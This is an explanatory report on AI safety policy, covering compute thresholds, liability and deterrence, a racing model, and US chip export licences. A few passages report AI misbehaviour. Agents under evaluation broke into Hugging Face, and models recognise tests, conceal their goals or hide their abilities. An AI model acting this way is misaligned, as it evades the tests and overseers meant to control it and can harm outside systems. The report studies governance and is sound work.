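# How compute governance, laboratory practices, standards and liability are used to make AI developers apply safety measures

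## Why developers may not apply safety measures that exist

A technical safety measure is a step that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities or blocking requests for help with a weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), already use many such measures, but they largely decide for themselves how many to use and how thoroughly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

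Policies that aim to get companies to adopt safety measures work mainly by making it harder or more expensive to leave a measure out. Whether these policies succeed depends on what the measures cost and what a company gains by skipping them.

### The measures and their costs

Developers can act on a model while they train it, before they release it and while people use it.

| Measure | Example | Main cost to the developer |
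|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removing certain virology papers from the training data | Money, and poorer data where the filter makes mistakes |
| Safety training | Teaching the model to refuse bomb-making requests, even disguised ones | Constant rework as attackers find new disguises; refusals of harmless requests |
| Capability testing | Asking biologists to check whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen | Experts' time and a later release |
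| Input and output filters | Running a second program that blocks dangerous questions and answers | Extra computing power |
| Access limits | Offering a new model only to vetted customers at first | Lost or postponed sales |
| Weight security | Requiring two employees to approve any copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Slower work for the company's own researchers |
| Containment and monitoring of agents | Cutting an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, off from the internet while a monitor reads its reasoning | Tasks that the agent can no longer do |

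None of these measures works every time. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe "defence-in-depth", in which a developer combines several measures so that one catches what another misses. Each added measure increases the developer's costs, and nobody can yet measure well how much the combination reduces risk.

Delay is probably the largest cost of safety measures for a frontier developer. In its share prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic conceded that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a month of extra testing uses up a good part of the time in which a model earns most of its money. Safety measures can also make models less useful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious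 as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on its newest models after customers complained about frequent refusals.

### The incentive problem

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images, where the victim, rather than the developer, bears the psychological and social harm. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. On average it prevents $100 million of damage, so it is well worth its cost. But if the developer would bear only $500 million of the $10 billion, the measure saves the developer an average of $5 million, for a net loss of $25 million.

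Competitors would bear some of the damage too. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A developer that prevents such an incident protects its rivals' sales at its own expense. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment, but that duty covers only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

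Competition is a second pressure against applying safety measures. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Anthropic used this argument to explain why it removed a commitment to pause development from its safety rules in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's October prospectus to mean that it will slow down only if the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

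The website The State of AI points out that the risk factors in a prospectus are legal statements for which a company is liable, which is a reason to take them more seriously than a blog post. Liability also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so a prospectus needs some care as evidence. Anthropic's remark about slower capability gains shows that the company recognises the trade-off, but it gives no figure for how much speed the company has given up.

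Finally, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer applied a measure. Developers know which problems came up in training and how a model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues found that they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Companies also run models internally that are more capable than any the public can use. Models can cause harm at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

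Even the developer may not know how its models will behave outside tests. Models have become better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models follow their intended goals "may decline as a result" of their growing skill at concealment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. An inspector with full access to the company's records would face the same uncertainty.

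### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to represent the pressure from rivals. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

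A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range up to a maximum µ, which measures how much skill counts. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which matters little if µ is 50 and a great deal if µ is 1.

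Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Against this stands a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The two balance at

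*s* = µ/(*en*),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). When µ is as large as *en* or larger, every team chooses full safety.

The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all capabilities are public. With µ = 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
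|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity between teams and, in most cases, with the number of teams. Extra teams lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, risk also rises when teams know about their rivals' capabilities. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team without this information has less reason to.

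The information in the model concerns capability, so the results do not imply that transparency in general is dangerous. Publishing benchmark scores resembles the public case in the table, but the model includes nothing like an audit of a company's safeguards, since nobody in it inspects a rival's precautions or punishes weak ones.

The model omits much else. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps, listing differing levels of enmity, uncertain knowledge of capabilities and a race that unfolds over time as possible refinements. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, in *ai arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator and argued that products need some safety anyway to work in the real world. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas in the 2026 market none of the leading companies has kept its lead for long, as Yeni Şafak noted. Short leads make winning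 any one round less valuable, though they may also keep every round close.

In the model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else, yet teams still cut precautions. Real companies that can leave part of the damage to outsiders have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model. The percentages are not forecasts, but the model shows that the structure of a contest can make teams reckless even when they would all suffer from the disaster.

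### The deterrence condition

A penalty changes the calculation. The standard condition in the economics of law enforcement is that a self-interested firm complies when

*C* < *p* × *S*,

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *p* the chance that the authorities catch and penalise a firm that skips it, and *S* the size of the sanction.

If we ignore the firm's own accident losses for now, a $100 million fine with a 10 percent chance of being paid gives an expected penalty of $10 million, so the firm skips the $30 million measure. The authorities could change that by raising the chance above 30 percent or the fine above $300 million. They could also reduce *C*. If $22 million of the cost is sales lost to rivals who release sooner, applying the rule to those rivals too would remove most of that loss. The measure would then cost about $8 million, and the original fine would be enough.

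A firm cannot pay more than it has, which limits how much fines can deter it. A company with $200 million in assets would lose the same amount to a $300 million fine as to a $3 billion one. If compliance cost $30 million, the company would comply only if the chance of paying the fine exceeded 15 percent. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Non-monetary sanctions, such as a ban on selling the model, can still affect such a firm.

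The condition assumes that a company cares only about costs and penalties, but developers have other reasons to be careful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business. Customers who complain about refusals discourage caution, but they would presumably also leave after a scandal. A reputation for safety can also help recruit researchers, who are scarce and choose where to work. The State of AI cites Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and found the work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

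Sincere concern is harder for outsiders to establish. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested members with the power to elect most of the board. Mowshowitz is sceptical because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and because he thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A case where the company did make a sacrifice is a better test. Anthropic refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War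 designated the company a supply-chain risk. Restricting customers differs from spending weeks on testing, but fines and sales alone do not easily explain the refusal.

These motives fit into the condition as an extra term *R*, the value a company itself places on taking the measure, including any accident losses it would avoid:

*C* < *p* × *S* + *R*.

In the example, the firm would comply only if *R* exceeded $20 million. *R* differs from company to company, and competition can reduce it. A rule therefore matters most for the developers with the least concern of their own, who are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

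### What any mechanism has to do

The chance *p* depends on whether the rule applies to the company, whether someone with the power to act learns what the company did, and whether they can show that it broke the rule. In the example, the 10 percent could come from a 25 percent chance that the regulator finds out and a 40 percent chance that it can prove a breach. Because these chances multiply, the expected penalty is zero if any one of them is zero, however large the fine.

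To make a developer apply safety measures, a mechanism has to cover the developer, reveal breaches, specify its requirements clearly, and attach consequences to breaches. An enforcement gap exists where it fails to do any of these. A law may exempt a company that trains its models abroad. A company may skip tests on a model that it uses only internally, where nobody outside would notice. A duty to take "appropriate" precautions leaves a company room to choose the cheapest ones and claim that it has complied. The fine for a proven breach may be smaller than the profit from releasing a model early.

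Rules also differ in when they apply. Some, such as duties to test a model, report the results or obtain a licence, apply before any harm occurs. They let authorities step in while harm can still be prevented, but the authorities need to know in advance which precautions are worth requiring, and little is known about this for AI. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people exposed. Laws also take years to write, while the best models improve from month to month.

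Other rules act after harm has occurred, chiefly through liability, where a court orders a company to pay damages. Nobody has to list the right precautions beforehand, and developers who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them. But liability deters developers only if victims can trace the harm to someone, which Bengio and colleagues doubt will be easy when a model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the user all contributed. The damages must also be small enough for someone to pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability for a disaster of that size deters too little and compensates few of the victims.

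Governments and companies have tried or proposed several ways to get developers to apply safety measures, most of which act before harm occurs. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if they appear. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a company's safety claims are true and whether it has met its duties. Technical standards define adequate testing or security. Statutes turn some of these steps into legal duties with penalties. Liability lets injured people claim damages, in many cases only if the developer failed to take reasonable care. Governments can also control computing power by restricting who obtains the chips that large models need, and some laws cover developers based on how much computation they use to train a model.

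## Training-compute thresholds that decide which developers are covered

Laws on frontier AI have to separate a few powerful models from many ordinary ones. Most do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In the European Union, for example, a developer has extra duties if its model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train.

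### Why regulators count compute

Training compute is an indirect sign of danger, linked to it by a chain of correlations that Heim and Koessler (2024) describe in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage because people can misuse them for worse purposes and rely on them more heavily. Each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

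They recommend it anyway, largely for practical reasons. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so they work out beforehand how much compute it will take, and a regulator can require precautions before the model exists. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also expensive: Heim and Koessler estimate that, in 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for one of 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold aimed at the costliest models therefore exempts smaller developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out.

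For large language models, a standard estimate of training compute is

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *C* now stands for compute (not for the cost of a safety measure, as in the deterrence condition), *N* for the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* for the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each, which makes six. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and *N* then counts only the part in use.

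A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's, which is 10²⁶. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, training the model in the example would take 16,000 of these chips about 12 weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

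### The thresholds in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, as a guide | None |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue; in California, more than $500 million |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |

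The lower EU figure identifies general-purpose models, whose developers have duties such as keeping technical documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold.

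California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only if the company's revenue in the previous year also exceeded $500 million. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that affiliates' revenue counts towards this total, so a company cannot avoid these duties by moving its sales to a subsidiary. Lawmakers first set the figure at $100 million, and an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the increase among several changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

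The 2023 US executive order would have required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order had little opportunity to have an effect, because no known model exceeded that threshold at the end of December 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*), and President Trump revoked the order the following month.

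The order also left open what counts as training. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. A developer could pretrain a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then train it on more general data with another 4 × 10²⁵, for a total above the 10²⁶ threshold even though neither step crosses it alone. The EU closes this gap by adding up the compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

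Counting all fine-tuning is also a problem because so many people do it. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on the Hugging Face website alone. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They chose this figure because, under a published scaling law, the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from noise requires about 14.4 percent more compute.

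The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model poses systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A company that modified the example model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take on these duties only if it could not find out or estimate the original compute.

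### How thresholds age

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, or falls about threefold a year. Other estimates of the yearly gain are about sixfold, or 16- to 60-fold. The estimates may differ partly because, as Heim and Koessler note, researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning.

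If the gain is a factor of *g* per year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶/*g*² FLOP in two years. The costs below are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 chip prices.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $8 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $270,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | $19,000 |

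With a threefold gain, the model would still just exceed the EU's threshold but fall far below California's. With a 16-fold gain, it would need about one twenty-fifth of the compute in the EU's threshold, which a small company could easily afford. The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, since a rate that held over a short period may not hold for two years. But even at the lowest estimate, California's law would not cover new models as capable as those it was written for.

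Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, by about four times a year according to Heim and Koessler. In mid-2024 they could identify only a handful of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 at the end of that year. The law firm Orrick calls the equivalent risk in California "scope creep" (*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier while missing efficient ones that are just as capable.

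Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this would bring in many more small companies and universities. Cheaper chips would also put more small developers above it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which by itself would cut the cost of a 10²⁶ run from $70 million to about $35 million in that time. They also see reason to raise the threshold if experience shows that models of a certain size are safe, or if society gets better at defending itself against them.

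The EU can update its thresholds faster than California can. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act lets the Commission change the thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but lawmakers removed that power.

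A threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold would rise while dangerous capabilities required less compute to develop.

### Capability that training compute does not capture

Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade because, with a given method, training with less compute produces a weaker model. But developers can change the method, for example by using distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed by up to 90 percent, so a student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 10²⁶. The student's developer doesn't have to train the teacher, because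 it can use an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to correct for this reduction when calculating a student's compute, though their estimate comes from experiments that were not designed to measure it.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually took only about 1 percent as much. They wrote this before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), industry observers by mid-2025 put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics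 and coding.

Counting reinforcement learning compute, as California does, only partly helps, because a FLOP spent on it may improve a model more than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A threshold between the two would have covered the older model and exempted its more capable successor. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for rules that assume ever larger pretraining runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan still expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass today's thresholds, so the smaller models close behind them are more likely to fall below the thresholds.

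None of the thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after deployment. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it works on a problem for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can typically make up for 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶. Each answer costs more, so this is a poor way to run a chatbot for millions of people, but it could be worthwhile for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in widely used software.

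How to count training compute is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the compute of a model that keeps learning after its release. A company just above a threshold would have reason to choose a counting method that put it below, and a regulator could check the count only by examining the company's training records.

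### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by arguing that they should decide only which models deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, work this way. The Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, whatever they publish.

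The AI Act largely follows this approach. A developer whose model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Some models above the threshold are harmless, but their developers have to do little more than file a notification and run some tests. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because nobody has to examine it. The Commission can designate such a model only after someone notices it. In California, a model below 10²⁶ stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

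### Capability tests

Regulators could instead decide coverage by what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. Such a definition would cover a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute, and leave out a harmless one trained with a lot.

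However, capability tests are easier to manipulate than a compute count. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter the results, and that testers can rarely prove a model lacks an ability. A company could choose tests on which its model does badly or train it to underperform, and a model might also hide its abilities on its own. The results also come too late to trigger precautions during training.

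Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous finding brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one. Small developers could also face a heavy burden, since each would have to run costly tests just to learn whether the law applied to it. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would test only models that have crossed a compute threshold.

### Rules for companies instead of models

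Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute.

The duties would then extend to risks that do not depend on any one model's training compute, such as a company failing to protect a secret algorithm from foreign spies or running hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. The law would also not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it was training and using.

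A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the manoeuvre would be obvious. A start-up with a $50 million budget would know at once that it was exempt. The test would also cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing, whereas California's revenue test would exempt that laboratory from the heavier duties.

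SB 53 mixes the two approaches. A single model above 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer, and some of the company's duties concern how it is run, such as protecting employees who report dangers. But the company must publish a report before releasing a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still faces as it puts the law into practice.

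A spending test is weak because dangerous capabilities may not stay with big spenders. In the two-year calculation above, even the slowest efficiency gain cut the cost of renting chips for a capability that had required 10²⁶ operations to about $8 million, far below the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text. If small companies could build models that help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the largest developers would not cover those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but concede that they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate models behind the frontier.

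## Chip export licences and cloud providers as points of control

A government can use compute to decide which developers have legal duties, and it can also control who gets compute. The United States does this by requiring licences to export advanced AI chips. Some researchers would also give a role to compute providers, the companies that rent out large numbers of these chips, usually as a cloud service.

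### From lithography machine to data centre

Few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. Manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, use those machines to make chips that Nvidia, AMD and a few other companies design. Other firms build the chips into servers, and data-centre operators install thousands of them in one place.

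*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, argues that governments can use compute to influence who builds AI systems, partly because few companies supply it. A government with authority over one of these suppliers can cut off a buyer who has no other source. Chips also suit this kind of control because they are physical. A developer can copy an algorithm or a trained model as a file, but has to obtain every chip from someone. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and officials can measure their computing power.

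Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It can therefore require a dealer to get a licence before sending Malaysia an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan. This power depends on buyers lacking a good substitute. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market when Nvidia's first licensed H200 chips arrived in August 2026.

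### The steps of an export licence

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department applied a "presumption of denial" to export licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, meaning it would normally refuse them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, then switched to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

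An exporter first checks whether the chip qualifies. The rule uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit and still face the presumption of denial.

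The exporter then applies for a licence and certifies that the sale meets these conditions:

| Subject | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| US supply | The sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them |
| Volume | China and Macau receive at most half as much computing power from this type of chip as US customers have |
| Military use | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes |
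| Remote users | The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists those from China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely |
| Model weights | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission |
| Site security | How the buyer physically protects the chips |
| Independent test | An American laboratory with no stake in the sale will check the chips' performance |

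The bureau and other agencies then decide whether to approve the application. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from other countries still face the presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States first, with a 25 percent tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The laboratory tests each shipment there, usually by sampling, and the exporter sends the result to the bureau. Finally, the Chinese government has to let the chips in.

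### Chips licensed and chips delivered

From December 2025 to May 2026, exporters asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing.

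It is much less clear how many chips China has received. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far. The committee's documents still listed several of the largest approved orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

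Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. That figure covers Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, of which the H200 is one model, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Republic World, citing Reuters, reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with the sales figure. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, the price would have been at most $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for several times that. Many of them may have been sold at another time, or the estimate may be too high.

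On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, so it has restricted imports even though those companies need more computing power. A threat to withhold chips has less effect on a country that is already limiting its own purchases.

### Diversion and a stalled investigation

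Much of what the bureau knows about a buyer comes from the buyer, through an exporter who wants to make the sale. One approved company, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing. The New York Times found the building empty, and the park's property managers had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with an investment company under US restrictions.

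Chips are also hard to track after a sale. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after it started importing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia. Megaspeed was developing data centres for Chinese clients, and investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected the data centres and found the hardware where it should be. But Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reported that trade records analysed by Bloomberg suggested the count had missed 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had inspected other warehouses that held the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found there.

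In August 2025, Nvidia's chief lawyer asked the bureau's investigators for a meeting, and they declined. Late that year, the Justice Department asked the bureau to pause its work and later took over the case as a criminal investigation. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* notes that the New York Times, which revealed the pause, did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision. Other agencies had proposed adding Megaspeed to a list of companies that need extra licences, but the Commerce Department did not add it.

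Megaspeed denies the allegations and says that Singapore closed its own investigation without taking action against it. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Whether or not the allegations are true, a long pause in an investigation makes other companies think a penalty is less likely, which lowers *p* in the deterrence condition. Some researchers would prefer chips that report their own location.

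### Licences with safety conditions

US export licences serve national security, and at present they do not require AI safety measures. A Chinese laboratory could meet every condition in the January rule without testing any model for dangerous capabilities. The condition on model weights, which resembles a safety measure, is meant to keep the weights away from military users and other prohibited parties.

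A government could add safety conditions to chip export licences. For example, a licence could require a buyer who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to test whether it helps people make biological weapons, and to let an inspector see the results. A buyer who broke these conditions would get no more chips. This could deter a company that needs new chips every year more than a large fine would, even if the company has too few assets to pay fines or damages.

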